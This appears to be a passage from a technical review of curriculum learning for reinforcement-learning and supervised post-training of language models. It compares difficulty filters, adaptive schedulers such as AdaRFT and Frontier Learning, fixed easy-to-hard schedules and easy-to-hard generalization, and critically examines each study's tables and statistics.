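A 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.8% when trained with the 0.3–0.7 filter and 39.6% with plain GRPO. On one benchmark, the filter improved the larger model's score by 4.8 points over plain GRPO. The paper's advertised gain of up to 12 points matches that model's improvement on the same benchmark over its score before reinforcement learning.

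Filters that removed only hard problems or only easy ones averaged between 23.8% and 25.9%, worse than the 26.3% with no filter. By the zero-gradient argument, removing only the groups with no right answers should do little harm, yet it lowered accuracy to 24.9%. Those groups may have carried some signal, because Bae and colleagues also rewarded answers for their format and language. But the difference could easily be chance, since one more correct answer on AIME raised the score on that test by about 3.3 points and the five-benchmark average by 0.7.

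The narrowest filter, 0.4–0.6, passed plain GRPO's best validation score in less than half as many updates. However, it needed so many extra answers to fill each batch that training could take longer overall. Sampling noise is part of the reason it needed so many. With 16 attempts per problem, the filter accepts a problem only if the model gets seven, eight or nine right. Even when the model's true success rate is exactly 50%, the filter accepts the problem only 55% of the time, while the 0.3–0.7 filter would accept it 92% of the time.

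### Moving a target difficulty

AdaRFT avoids discarding answers by estimating difficulty in advance. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning*, gave each problem a fixed score from 0 to 100, based on how often a 7-billion-parameter math model failed it. The training program then adjusts a target difficulty, T:

1. Choose the problems with scores closest to T. There are 1,024 in each batch.
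2. Train on them and record the average success rate, R.
3. Change T by 50 × tanh(2(R − 0.5)), keeping it between the lowest and highest scores, and return to step 1.

The tanh function limits large changes in T. T rises by 27 points if the model solves 80% of a batch and falls by 5 if it solves 45%. The difficulty scores need to put the problems in roughly the right order, but they don't have to match the trained model's own success rates, because T keeps moving until the model solves about half of each batch.

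Shi and colleagues compared AdaRFT with three baselines: random order, random order after removing problems with success rates of at most 10% or at least 90%, and a preset schedule that raised the difficulty steadily. The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks after 100 steps.

| Model and training problems | Random order | Filtered in advance | Preset schedule | AdaRFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
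| 1.5B, mostly hard | 37.4% | 37.2% | 37.2% | 40.5% |
| 1.5B, balanced | 37.2% | 37.9% | 37.3% | 41.1% |
| 1.5B, mostly easy | 38.5% | 38.2% | 38.1% | 39.2% |
| 7B, mostly hard | 44.2% | 45.4% | 45.5% | 46.8% |
| 7B, balanced | 44.7% | 44.6% | 44.3% | 46.9% |
| 7B, mostly easy | 45.1% | 45.0% | 43.5% | 45.9% |

AdaRFT was best in all six settings, though the smallest gains were under one point. It helped least when most problems were easy. Training in random order took 13 to 43 extra steps to match the accuracy AdaRFT reached at step 40 or 60. These runs used PPO, which compares rewards with a learned prediction instead of a group average, so they don't test the GRPO argument directly.

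The savings don't account for the computation needed to score the problems' difficulty. Shi and colleagues used 128 attempts per problem, or 1.28 million answers for a set of 10,000 problems. If the model wrote one answer per problem at each step, the training run took about 102,000 answers. Many runs can share the scores, and the researchers published theirs. They found that estimates from 64 attempts were within five percentage points of the full estimate over 90% of the time. This somewhat overstates the accuracy of the smaller sample, because its attempts were also part of the full estimate. Difficulty ratings from people or another language model would take less computation, but their correlations with the math model's success rate were only about −0.3.

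### Bandits and new problems

Self-Evolving Curriculum (SEC) and DUMP, both from 2025, choose between categories of problems instead of scoring each problem. Like the bandit teachers of Graves and colleagues, they learn which categories are worth sampling as training goes on. DUMP and the version of SEC that Faro and colleagues tested both score a category by the size of its advantages. With the standard GRPO formula, the average absolute advantage in a group is 2√(m(1 − m)), where m is the fraction of answers that are right. This is 1 when half the answers are right, 0.66 when one in eight is right, and zero when all the rewards are equal. The score therefore favours problems of medium difficulty, and it can be computed from the answers already generated for training.

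A better choice of problems can't help much once the model has learned everything useful in a fixed set. Frontier Learning therefore creates new problems during training. It uses programs that can generate any number of puzzles from a few settings, such as the number of dice and the number of sides on each. A combination of settings is called a level, and the method keeps a list of promising levels:

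1. Choose levels from the list, favouring those with high scores and those it hasn't used recently.
2. Replace some of them with random levels, and slightly change one setting in some of the others. Changes are most likely for levels with success rates between 5% and 95%.
3. Generate problems from the chosen levels and train on them with GRPO.
4. Update the scores from the same answers. When the list is full, a new level replaces the one with the lowest priority.

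A problem scores zero if every attempt fails, and otherwise 1 minus its success rate. A problem with one right answer in eight attempts scores 0.875, and one with four scores 0.5. A level's score is the average over its recent problems. If every problem in a level has the same success rate and the model makes eight attempts at each, the expected score is highest at a success rate of about 26%. At lower rates, too many problems score zero because all eight attempts fail. The method therefore favours somewhat harder levels than a p(1 − p) rule would.

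The table shows accuracy on levels that Faro and colleagues kept out of training, averaged over four runs.

| Task and model | Steps | Fixed pool, uniform | Fixed pool, SEC | Best baseline | Frontier Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, Qwen3-4B-Base | 200 | 44.2% | 40.1% | 44.7% | 50.9% |
| Countdown, Llama-3.2-3B | 200 | 25.3% | 29.5% | 33.8% | 39.2% |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 200 | 39.5% | 34.3% | 41.1% | 45.2% |
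| Decimal arithmetic, Qwen3-4B-Base | 200 | 28.0% | 29.1% | 31.0% | 34.7% |
| Dice, Qwen3-4B-Base | 500 | 31.9% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 71.8% |
| Largest island, Olmo3-7B | 500 | 45.3% | 48.3% | 52.0% | 73.7% |

In Countdown, the model must write an arithmetic expression that produces a target number. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle, and in the island task the model must find the area of the largest connected region in a grid. SEC beat uniform sampling in four of the six cases, mostly by small margins, so choosing better problems from a fixed pool helped little.

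The large gains came in the longer runs, where the baselines stopped improving after 100 to 200 steps. On the dice task, Frontier Learning reached only 33.5% when it added random new levels but made no small changes to existing ones. With the small changes and no random levels, it reached 62.5%. New problems therefore helped mainly when they were close to ones the model could already partly solve. The method needs a program that can generate problems and check the answers, which rules out most mathematics and science questions written by people.

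### Feedback or a preset schedule

Pant, Tonmoy and Fu (2026), in *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?*, tested whether using feedback to adjust the curriculum works better than following a preset schedule. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on Countdown problems with two to five numbers, using four answers per problem. The preset schedule moved gradually from two numbers towards five, with some problems of neighbouring difficulty mixed in.

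The feedback version used the same schedule but tested the model every 100 steps on 100 problems for each count of numbers. The schedule sped up when accuracy was above preset thresholds and slowed down when accuracy was below a second, lower set. If accuracy on the easy problems fell below its earlier best, the program mixed in a wider range of difficulties. The table shows final accuracy for four random seeds.

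| Seed | Plain GRPO | Preset schedule | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 43.2% | 44.5% | 45.8% |
| 43 | 47.0% | 41.9% | 58.9% |
| 44 | 7.7% | 19.2% | 25.1% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 34.3% | 39.9% |
| Average | 26.4% | 35.0% | 42.4% |

Feedback beat the preset schedule with every seed, but more than half the total difference came from seed 43. Pant and colleagues don't claim statistical significance, and they used seed 42 to calibrate the settings. Plain GRPO almost completely failed with two seeds, and with the other two it did about as well as the preset schedule or better. The preset curriculum therefore seems to have helped mainly by preventing failed runs. Such failures may be more likely with groups of only four, since a problem with a 5% success rate gives a signal just 19% of the time.

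In three of the runs, the model learned faster than planned, so the program moved on to harder problems sooner. With seed 44, the model stalled and began to forget easy problems, so the program widened the mix of problems instead. In a follow-up with seed 43, turning off the widening lowered accuracy from 58.9% to 26.2%. But the researchers chose that seed because its schedule had changed the most, so the typical effect may be smaller.

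In one set of timings, training took 12.9 hours with feedback, 11.5 with the preset schedule and 10.8 with plain GRPO. The feedback run took about 20% longer than plain GRPO for the same number of updates. Pant and colleagues didn't compare their method with AdaRFT, SEC or DUMP.

### Easy-to-hard progress without a scheduler

A scheduler may be unnecessary if the training set already contains a suitable range of difficulties. Huang and colleagues found that their models moved from short problems to longer ones without a schedule, and worked out how the gaps between difficulty levels affect this progression. This is an implicit curriculum like the one Wu and colleagues measured in image networks, except that here the model can't learn the hard problems until it has learned easier ones.

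Each problem in the theory is a series of L operations, and the model is rewarded only for the final result. The training set draws equally from several values of L, each R times the one before. With R = 3 and a shortest length of 5, the lengths are 5, 15 and 45.

Huang and colleagues show that the gradient from problems of length L is roughly proportional to Δ^L(1 − Δ), where Δ is close to the chance of getting a single step right. The factor Δ^L is approximately the success rate on the whole problem. If Δ were 0.9 at every length, the model would solve about 59% of problems with 5 steps, 21% with 15, and under 1% with 45. In the actual model, Δ is lower for longer problems because there are more operations to choose from.

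As the model masters one length, 1 − Δ approaches zero and the gradient from that length fades. If the next length is only a few times longer, the model already solves some of those problems by then, so learning continues smoothly. If the next length is far longer, the model still solves almost none of those problems by then. It improves very slowly until they become solvable, then learns them quickly. The theory predicts smooth progress when R stays constant as problems get larger and long plateaus when R grows with them, but it doesn't give a cutoff for a particular model.

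In a small experiment with problems of lengths 5, 15 and 45, the model progressed from one length to the next. When the problems were only of lengths 5 and 35, its reward on the longer ones stayed near zero throughout training.

They also trained two Qwen models to multiply whole numbers, using GRPO with eight answers per problem. Trained on one length at a time, the 1.5-billion-parameter model passed 90% accuracy on 3- and 4-digit numbers within 100 steps, but its accuracy on 5-digit numbers was zero after 1,000 steps. They then compared training this model on a mix of every length from 3 to 9 digits with training it on only 3, 6 and 9 digits. For the 4-billion-parameter model, they compared a mix of 4, 6 and 10 digits with a mix of 4, 10 and 18 digits.

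With small gaps between lengths, accuracy on each length began to improve soon after accuracy on the previous one, and the model made some progress on the longest. With large gaps, progress stalled for long periods, and accuracy on the longest numbers stayed at zero. The comparison is cleaner for the smaller model because both of its mixes end at nine digits. The larger model's second mix goes up to 18 digits, so it is harder as well as more widely spaced.

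The proof assumes that the model already knows each operation and that applying the operations in the wrong order almost never gives the right answer. It also treats length as the only source of difficulty, whereas a hard mathematics problem may require an idea that appears in none of the easier ones. The results of Motwani and colleagues are hard to reconcile with the theory. Training on a random mix of one to five linked word problems did not improve performance on long chains, even though the gaps in length were small.

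Huang and colleagues built on a 2025 study by a different Zhang and colleagues, who varied the difficulty of the training problems under controlled conditions. Huang and colleagues report that, in that study, RLVR improved reasoning most on problems just beyond what the model could already do, and that training on other difficulty levels stopped helping early. The two findings are compatible, since a broad mix with small gaps always includes some problems at the edge of the model's ability. But with such a mix, many attempts go to problems that are far too easy or too hard, which schedulers are meant to avoid.

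### Forgetting, retesting and current practice

Concentrating on medium-difficulty problems could let the model forget what it has mastered. Keeping easy problems in every batch protects against this less in GRPO than in supervised training, because a problem has no effect while all the model's answers to it are right. It affects training again once some of those answers are wrong. Continuing to test the model on mastered problems therefore helps protect against forgetting. Dynamic sampling does this automatically if those problems stay in the set it draws from. Frontier Learning returns to levels it hasn't used for a while, and Pant and colleagues test easy problems separately. AdaRFT protects less well because it lowers the target difficulty only when the model does badly on the current problems, not when it forgets easier ones.

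Success rates measured before training also go out of date. Bae and colleagues saved the batches their online filter selected and tested the initial model on them. The later batches were harder for that model, so a filter based on its original success rates could have removed problems that became useful later. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 28.4% with the best filter applied before training and 30.1% with the best online filter.

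Filtering in advance is nevertheless common. Shi and colleagues report that the developers of Open Reasoner Zero, Kimi k1.5 and ZR1-1.5B, all released in 2025, measured success rates on their full problem sets and removed problems that were too easy or too hard. The filter is simple to add, but in Shi and colleagues' own experiments it was rarely much better than random order.

The same loss of signal occurs when another language model scores the answers instead of an automatic checker. In *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (Kim, Ho and colleagues, 2026), a second model compares two answers to each request. If it rates them equally good, it adds a requirement to the request so that the answers are more likely to differ in quality. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 52.0 on three instruction-following tests, versus 50.5 with unchanged requests. Adding requirements to every request, or to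 requests chosen at random, did worse.

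## Fixed easy-to-hard schedules in language-model post-training

With a fixed schedule, the developer decides before training which difficulty levels the model will see and when. This is simpler than adaptive scheduling, which requires measuring what the model can do throughout training. Studies of fixed schedules on language models have had mixed results. Some report that accuracy on the hardest problems at least doubled, while others find no effect.

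### Five schedules, one result

Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, trained six models with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters on three sets of synthetic puzzles with exact difficulty levels. The first set consists of chains of arithmetic, such as working out how much rope Alex has from how much Joshua has, with 1 to 5 steps in training and up to 18 in the tests. The second asks for the total of several quantities, with 2 to 10 quantities in training and up to 19 in the tests. The third consists of knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which each character always lies or always tells the truth and the model has to work out which. These puzzles had 3 to 6 characters in training and up to 10 in the tests.

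They compared five schedules:

- random order, with every level equally likely
- one level at a time, easiest first
- one level at a time, hardest first
- a pool that starts with the easiest level and adds harder ones
- a pool that starts with the hardest level and adds easier ones

The table shows accuracy on the longest unseen problems after GRPO training with examples in random order or one level at a time, easiest first.

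| Test | Model | Untrained | Random order | Easiest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of 11 or more steps | Llama 3.2 1B | 3% | 27% | 28% |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 44% | 87% | 87% |
| | Qwen3 0.6B | 20% | 28% | 30% |
| | Qwen3 1.7B | 69% | 75% | 76% |
| Totals of 16 or more quantities | Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 53% | 52% |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 10% | 87% | 85% |
| | Qwen3 0.6B | 51% | 59% | 58% |

Training made a large difference to some models, but the order of the examples had almost no effect. The other schedules did no better, and the pattern was the same with PPO and with supervised training on worked solutions. Supervised training sometimes made a model worse at the harder puzzles.

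The tests had 128 problems per level, or 1,024 for the longest chains. With 1,024 problems and an accuracy near 27%, the difference between two runs has a standard error of about two points, so the experiment could miss a gain of three or four points but not one of ten. Mordig and colleagues compared only final accuracy, and they acknowledge that a curriculum might still speed up training.

### Phasing out the easy problems

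In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025) report large gains from a method they call E2H Reasoner. Their main tasks were Countdown, MATH and Blocksworld, in which the model plans how to rearrange blocks. They divided each task into four training levels, from trivial to hard, and kept a fifth, harder level for testing. In Blocksworld, the training problems needed 1, 2, 4 or 6 moves, and the fifth-level problems needed 8.

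The first experiment tested whether the easy problems were necessary. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 4% of the one-move problems and none of the longer ones. Training it with GRPO on six-move problems alone produced no improvement. Training on all four levels in random order brought it to 83% on four-move problems and 21% on six-move ones. Without the one-move problems, these figures were 15.5% and 0%. Much of the curriculum's apparent benefit therefore comes from having easy problems in the training set, which training in random order also includes.

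The main E2H schedule gives level k, numbered from 0 to K − 1, a weight of

exp(−(x − k)²/(2σ²)), where x = (K − 1)(t/T)^β,

and then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The centre of attention, x, moves from the easiest level to the hardest over T steps. A small β moves it quickly past the easy levels, and a large σ mixes in more of the neighbouring ones. With β = σ = 0.5, the formula gives these shares:

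| Point in training | Trivial | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 88% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| One quarter | 1% | 49% | 49% | 1% |
| Halfway | 0% | 6% | 77% | 17% |
| End | 0% | 0% | 12% | 88% |

Parashar and colleagues argue that training must phase out easy problems quickly because the model overfits to them. A one-move Blocksworld problem has only four possible actions, so the model can earn a lot of reward by giving short answers without real planning.

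The second schedule is slower and based on a cosine curve. The trivial level's share falls from 50% to zero while the hard level's share rises from zero to 50%. Over the whole run, each level supplies a quarter of the problems, as in random order, so this schedule isolates the effect of order. The table shows accuracy on the unseen fifth level.

| Model | Task | Random order | One level at a time | Cosine | Best of three E2H settings |
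|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Blocksworld | 2.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 7.3% |
| | Countdown | 9.2% | 12.6% | 6.4% | 19.2% |
| | MATH | 25.7% | 25.6% | 28.6% | 27.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Blocksworld | 13.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 17.6% |
| | Countdown | 2.7% | 4.1% | 0.0% | 24.3% |
| | MATH | 10.2% | 12.5% | 15.8% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Blocksworld | 14.6% | 20.5% | 22.5% | 23.2% |
| | Countdown | 9.4% | 12.5% | 12.6% | 32.3% |
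| | MATH | 36.8% | 36.6% | 38.1% | 37.2% |

The order of training examples affected the results here, but it could hurt as well as help. The cosine ordering beat random order in five of the nine cases and scored zero in three of the other four.

The last column looks more consistent than it is, because it reports the best of three settings of β and σ. For the smallest model on Countdown, the three settings scored 7.3%, 19.2% and 10.2%, against 9.2% for random order. On Blocksworld they scored 7.3%, 0.7% and 0.0%, and the best setting there was the worst one on Countdown. Picking the best of many schedules also produced spurious gains in the image experiments of Wu and colleagues. Still, picking the best of three settings can't explain a gap as large as 24.3% against 2.7%.

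The random-order baseline also has weaknesses. Another table in the paper gives random order 5.3% instead of 2.6% in the first row. On MATH, the Llama model scored lower after random-order training than its untrained 13.6%, which suggests that the training settings suited it badly. The learning rate also decayed towards zero, which may have disadvantaged the schedules that put the hard problems last.

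### What the sample-complexity theorem assumes

Parashar and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how many samples a curriculum needs, in a simplified model of reinforcement learning. The bound for each stage grows with (L/ε)², where ε is the error allowed at that stage and L is a constant that they take to be smaller for easier stages. Suppose that each step back towards easier stages multiplies ε by a and divides L by b. Compared with the final stage alone, K stages together then need at most

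1 + (ab)^(−2) + (ab)^(−4) + … + (ab)^(−2(K−1))

times as many samples. With three stages and ab = 1.4, this comes to 1.77. The curriculum saves samples if learning the hard task directly takes more than 1.77 times as many as the final stage does. They offer 1.8 as a realistic figure, but the theorem doesn't derive it, and whether direct learning is that much harder is the very thing in dispute. The guarantee also allows for an error that depends on how far the best behaviour differs between stages, and more samples can't remove it.

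Every run used 12,800 problems, so the experiments don't show a saving in total samples. The 2.5- to 3-fold efficiency gain that the paper claims is measured in hard problems used, relative to a run that trained only on hard problems. The random-order run used 3,200 hard problems, fewer than the 3,580 in the E2H run.

### Solving problems that were out of reach

Training can raise a model's accuracy without enabling it to solve new problems. If the model already solves a problem once in 200 attempts, training may only make that rare solution more common. Researchers therefore also measure pass@k, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with that 1-in-200 success rate has a 72% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts.

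In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) measure reasoning capacity with pass@256. This measure is generous because AIME competition answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time.

Each of their three training rounds has three steps:

1. The model attempts each training problem up to 256 times, with three random seeds, and the number of attempts before the first success sets the difficulty.
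2. A teacher model writes worked solutions to between 20 and 43 problems near or beyond the limit of what the model can solve, and the model trains on them.
3. The model trains with GRPO on a chosen range of difficulties.

Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, average pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks rose by 9.8 points, whereas it fell by 0.5 with ordinary RLVR. Counting each model separately, the original models failed to solve 538 problems within 256 attempts. The trained models solved 226 of these but left 350 problems unsolved in total, so they must have failed on 38 that the original models had solved.

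The gain isn't good evidence for easy-to-hard order. Ordinary RLVR got no worked solutions, and no run had the solutions without the curriculum. The difficulty ranges also didn't consistently move from easy to hard. One model began with only the unsolved problems and finished with all levels. Qwen3-8B kept the same range in all three rounds, and ordinary RLVR gave it a higher pass@256 than the curriculum did on two of the three benchmarks. The single-attempt scores are also unreliable. One curriculum model's score on a set of MATH problems is 63.9% in one table but 46.1% in another, which lists 63.9% as its score for two attempts.

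### When the model needs replay

The results for supervised training are just as mixed. Jia and colleagues found that the better order depended on the difficulty score. In *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, Ding and Ye (2026) kept the scores fixed and varied the task. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on worked answers in easy-to-hard order, in random order, and in a half-mixed order that replaced half of each stage with random examples.

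| Task | Difficulty | Easy to hard | Half-mixed | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | Blank cells | 20.5% | 19.0% | 16.4% |
| iGSM (synthetic word problems) | Reasoning steps | 35.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% |
| Code | Another model's pass rate | 58.0% | 58.2% | 60.7% |

Each schedule scored highest on one test, but only the Sudoku test, with 1,000 puzzles, was large enough to give much evidence. The other two tests had 200 problems each, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of nearly five points, which is larger than any gap between schedules on those tests.

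Ding and Ye explain the pattern by how much training on one level helps another. Let Lᵢ be the loss on level i and gᵢ its gradient. A training step on level j with learning rate η changes the weights by −ηgⱼ. To a first approximation, the loss on level i then falls by η(gᵢ·gⱼ). A step on level i itself would have lowered it by η(gᵢ·gᵢ). The ratio of the two is what they call Relative Transfer:

Re(i, j) = (gᵢ·gⱼ)/(gᵢ·gᵢ).

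A value of 1 means training on level j lowers the loss on level i as much as training on level i would. A negative value means training on level j raises the loss on level i.

Suppose a model has two weights, the gradient on easy examples is (2, 0), and the learning rate η is 0.1. A step on easy examples lowers the easy loss by 0.4.

| Gradient on hard examples | Change in easy loss after a step on them | Relative Transfer |
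|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | −0.6 | 1.5 |
| (1, 2) | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| (−1, 2) | +0.2 | −0.5 |

In the first case, training can drop the easy examples because the model learns the same things from the hard ones. In the last case, the model will forget the easy examples unless training replays some of them. Ding and Ye found that training on the hardest level transferred strongly to the easier levels on Sudoku and much more weakly on the other two tasks, which fits the order of the results.

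Strong transfer explains why dropping the easy puzzles did no harm, but it doesn't by itself explain why the curriculum beat random order. The ratio also becomes erratic once the model has mastered a level, because gᵢ is then close to zero. If the easy gradient shrinks to (0.02, 0), the middle row's ratio rises from 0.5 to 50, and if it is (−0.02, 0), the ratio is −50. Ding and Ye estimated the ratio from only eight examples per level.

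They also built a scheduler that recalculates the ratios every 25 steps and replays the levels that get the least transfer. It beat the best fixed schedule on all three tasks, by 1.2 to 3.8 points. Most of these gains are within the noise, but a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's improvement from 67.3% to 87.5% on iGSM is not.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from how the teams made their comparisons.

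| Study | Budget | Repeated training runs | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mordig and colleagues | Equal updates | None reported | Learning rate chosen by a search |
| Parashar and colleagues | Equal updates | Three seeds | Best of three E2H settings |
| Cai and colleagues | Extra sampling and worked solutions for the curriculum | None reported | Difficulty range chosen for each model and round |
| Ding and Ye | Equal data | None reported | Shared settings, with two different learning rates given |

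The length of training may matter too. Mordig and colleagues used 41,000 to 49,000 problems in their arithmetic runs, three to four times as many as Parashar and colleagues used. If a curriculum mainly speeds up learning, its advantage could appear in the shorter runs but disappear by the end of the longer ones.

The model's success rate before training is a better-supported explanation. On the arithmetic chains, the smallest Llama model already solved between 39% and 95% of the problems at each training level, so nearly every group of answers provided a training signal. On Countdown, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model started at 16% on the trivial level and 0.1% on the hard one. Its gain from E2H was much larger on Countdown than on MATH, where it started at 18% to 40%.

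Low success on the hard levels isn't enough to make a schedule useful, though. The same small Llama model could add up seven to ten quantities only 4% to 10% of the time, yet training in random order raised this to between 94% and 98%. The training mix included shorter sums, most of which the model could already do, and each level added only one quantity. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that a finely graded mix can produce easy-to-hard progress without a schedule. In Blocksworld, the levels were further apart and the model started with almost no success.

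Sparse rewards can't explain every effect of order, because Jia et al. and Ding and Ye also found differences in supervised training. But those differences favoured hard-first or random order about as often as easy-first. The large gains from easy-first order all occurred in reinforcement learning.

Transfer between difficulty levels could also explain the null result. A five-step chain contains a four-step chain, so practice at either length should help with the other, and the order of training would then matter little. Mordig and colleagues didn't measure transfer, so this explanation is untested.

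Model size only partly explains the results. Mordig and colleagues saw no trend between 0.6 and 9 billion parameters, while the E2H gain on Countdown was larger for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model than for the smaller one. Size may matter mainly because larger models start with more ability. In Blocksworld, training on six-move problems alone taught the smaller Qwen model nothing, but the larger one learned from them despite initially solving only 1%. It then solved 48.3% of the eight-move problems, about twice as many as under the best E2H schedule. A Llama model of similar size also started at 1% on the six-move problems, but the same training left it at zero.

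## Curricula compared with training on easy problems alone

Nearly every curriculum described so far ends with the model training on hard problems with correct feedback. In easy-only training, the model gets labels or rewards only on easy problems and then has to solve harder ones. Both approaches rely on skills carrying over from easy problems to hard ones, so evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the other.

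### Four kinds of feedback on hard problems

Suppose a set of mathematics problems has five difficulty levels, and people have written trusted answers only for levels 1 to 3. Every training method in the table can use those answers, but the methods differ in what they use from levels 4 and 5.

| Training | Material from levels 4 and 5 | Possible with trusted answers for levels 1 to 3 only? |
|---|---|---|
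| Easy-only | None | Yes |
| With correct labels | Questions and correct answers | No |
| With a checker | Questions, and a verdict on each attempt | Only if the checker doesn't need the answers |
| With self-made labels | Questions, and the model's own answers | Yes |

A model trained only on easy problems would never see, for example, a level-5 question whose answer is 42. With correct labels, the model trains on the question and the answer 42, perhaps with a worked solution. With a checker, it might try 36 and get no reward, then try 42 and get one. With labels it makes itself, it might answer 36 five times and 42 three times, take the more common answer as correct, and train on a mistake.

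A checker for mathematics usually compares each attempt with a known answer, so somebody must already have solved the problem, whereas a checker for programs can run the code. *Absolute Zero* is therefore a checker method, while *R-Zero* relies on labels the model generates itself.

### What a successful curriculum leaves open

Suppose a model solves 20% of level-5 problems before training and 50% after a curriculum that runs from level 1 to level 5. If training had stopped after level 3, the model might have solved 20% of level-5 problems or 48%. The final score can't distinguish these cases, because the model also trained on levels 4 and 5 with correct feedback.

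The same goes for the implicit curriculum that Huang and colleagues studied, since the model also got rewards for solving the longer problems.

The difference matters most where people can check only the easier problems. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, cite evidence that PhD holders and students get as many as 40% of some specialized physics problems wrong. Researchers call supervising a model on such problems scalable oversight. People can't build a curriculum with correct feedback at every level in these cases. Failures are also hard to notice because the tests lack the same answers as the training data.

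### How much of the gap easy examples close

Hase and colleagues compared three versions of a model on hard test questions: one with no training examples, one with easy examples and one with hard examples. They measured the supervision gap recovered,

(Easy − Unsupervised)/(Hard − Unsupervised),

where each term is an accuracy on the hard questions. If the three versions score 50%, 58% and 60%, easy examples recover 80% of the gap.

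Their main model was Llama-2-70B, and the questions covered school and college science, general knowledge and school word problems. In the main experiments, they put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt and left the weights unchanged. They separated easy from hard questions by measures such as school grade, expert rating and number of reasoning steps. Easy word problems, for example, took two or three steps, and hard ones took six to eleven. Easy examples recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap on all six human measures of difficulty.

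Hase and colleagues think the easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has rather than teach it new skills. Accuracy depended on the difficulty of the examples as well as their format, so the examples did more than show the model how to lay out an answer. But some test questions may have been in the pretraining data, in which case the model could have memorized the answers.

Recovery was lower when the difficulty gap was wider. On college science questions, it was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones.

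The ratio also has two weaknesses. First, it doesn't show the size of the benefit. If hard examples add only two points, recovering the full benefit also adds only two points. Second, the hard-trained model is a weak comparison. Even when Hase and colleagues trained weights, they used only 160 examples, because they needed to keep enough hard questions for testing. A model trained on thousands of hard problems might outperform one trained only on easy problems by a much wider margin.

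Easy data can still be the better choice when the labels on hard data are unreliable. Hase and colleagues tested this on college science, assuming that hard examples were mislabelled twice as often as easy ones. Training on easy data was better once 10% of the easy examples and 20% of the hard ones were mislabelled.

### Judging hard solutions after training on easy ones

Recognizing a good solution is often easier than writing one, so Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained an evaluator as well as a problem-solving model in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. They split the MATH data set as in the example above, using solutions for levels 1 to 3 and only the questions for levels 4 and 5. The evaluator learned from easy problems to judge whether each step of a solution was correct. Because it then scored solutions to hard problems, this method is closer to self-made labels than to strict easy-only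 training.

One use of the scores is weighted voting. Suppose five of eight solutions end in 36 and the evaluator gives each 0.2, while three end in 42 and get 0.6 each. A majority vote picks 36, but weighted voting picks 42 because its scores total 1.8, compared with 1.0 for 36. Weighted voting consistently beat majority voting, by more on hard problems than on easy ones.

Sun and colleagues also used the evaluator to supply rewards in reinforcement learning. The table shows results for 7-billion-parameter models.

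| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions, levels 1–3 | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on all questions | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| Worked solutions, all levels | 51.7% | 13.7% | 31.4% |

Sun and colleagues emphasize that the model with human supervision on easy problems alone beat the one trained on solutions from every level. However, most of its improvement was on the easy levels. On levels 4 and 5, reinforcement learning added 1.1 points, or about three of the roughly 260 hard test problems. Sun and colleagues also chose each run's best checkpoint using validation problems from all five levels, so known answers to hard problems had some influence on the choice.

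An evaluator trained on introductory programming problems gave a clearer gain on harder ones. When it chose the best of 16 programs from a 34-billion-parameter model, the model fully solved 10.7% of interview-level problems. With only one attempt per problem, and so no programs to choose among, the same model solved 6.0% and a version trained on all levels solved 5.0%.

### Narrower levels and weaker transfer

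Kordi and colleagues tested seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and were more pessimistic. The benefit of training on one tenth of a data set shrank as the difficulty gap grew, and sometimes the training made performance worse.

The pattern varied across the six data sets. On ARC, a set of school science questions, fine-tuning brought almost no benefit at difficulty levels other than the one used for training. On GSM8K, the Qwen models improved moderately across levels, but the Llama models mostly didn't. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, models trained on the easiest tenth did well on nearby levels and worse from about the middle of the range up.

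Part of the disagreement with Hase and colleagues comes from how difficulty is defined. Kordi and colleagues based it on the answers of more than 4,000 language models per data set. One third-grade ARC question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. It falls in the hardest tenth for language models, while an eighth-grade question about the drawbacks of dams falls in the easiest tenth. A set that people consider hard can therefore contain many questions that models find easy, which makes transfer look better. For oversight, though, difficulty for humans determines which labels exist, so both definitions matter.

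The models also differed in their prior training. Hase and colleagues' main model had no instruction tuning, so a few examples could bring out a lot of unused ability. Kordi and colleagues' models had already learned to answer questions, which probably left less to gain.

Difficulty may not explain all of the losses. Fine-tuning on MATH's own solutions made every model worse, so Kordi and colleagues replaced many of them with correct solutions written by language models. The style of the training answers could have done similar harm on other data sets. Each group was also only a tenth of the questions, about 130 for GSM8K, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about four points. However, seven models showed a similar pattern, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the overall result.

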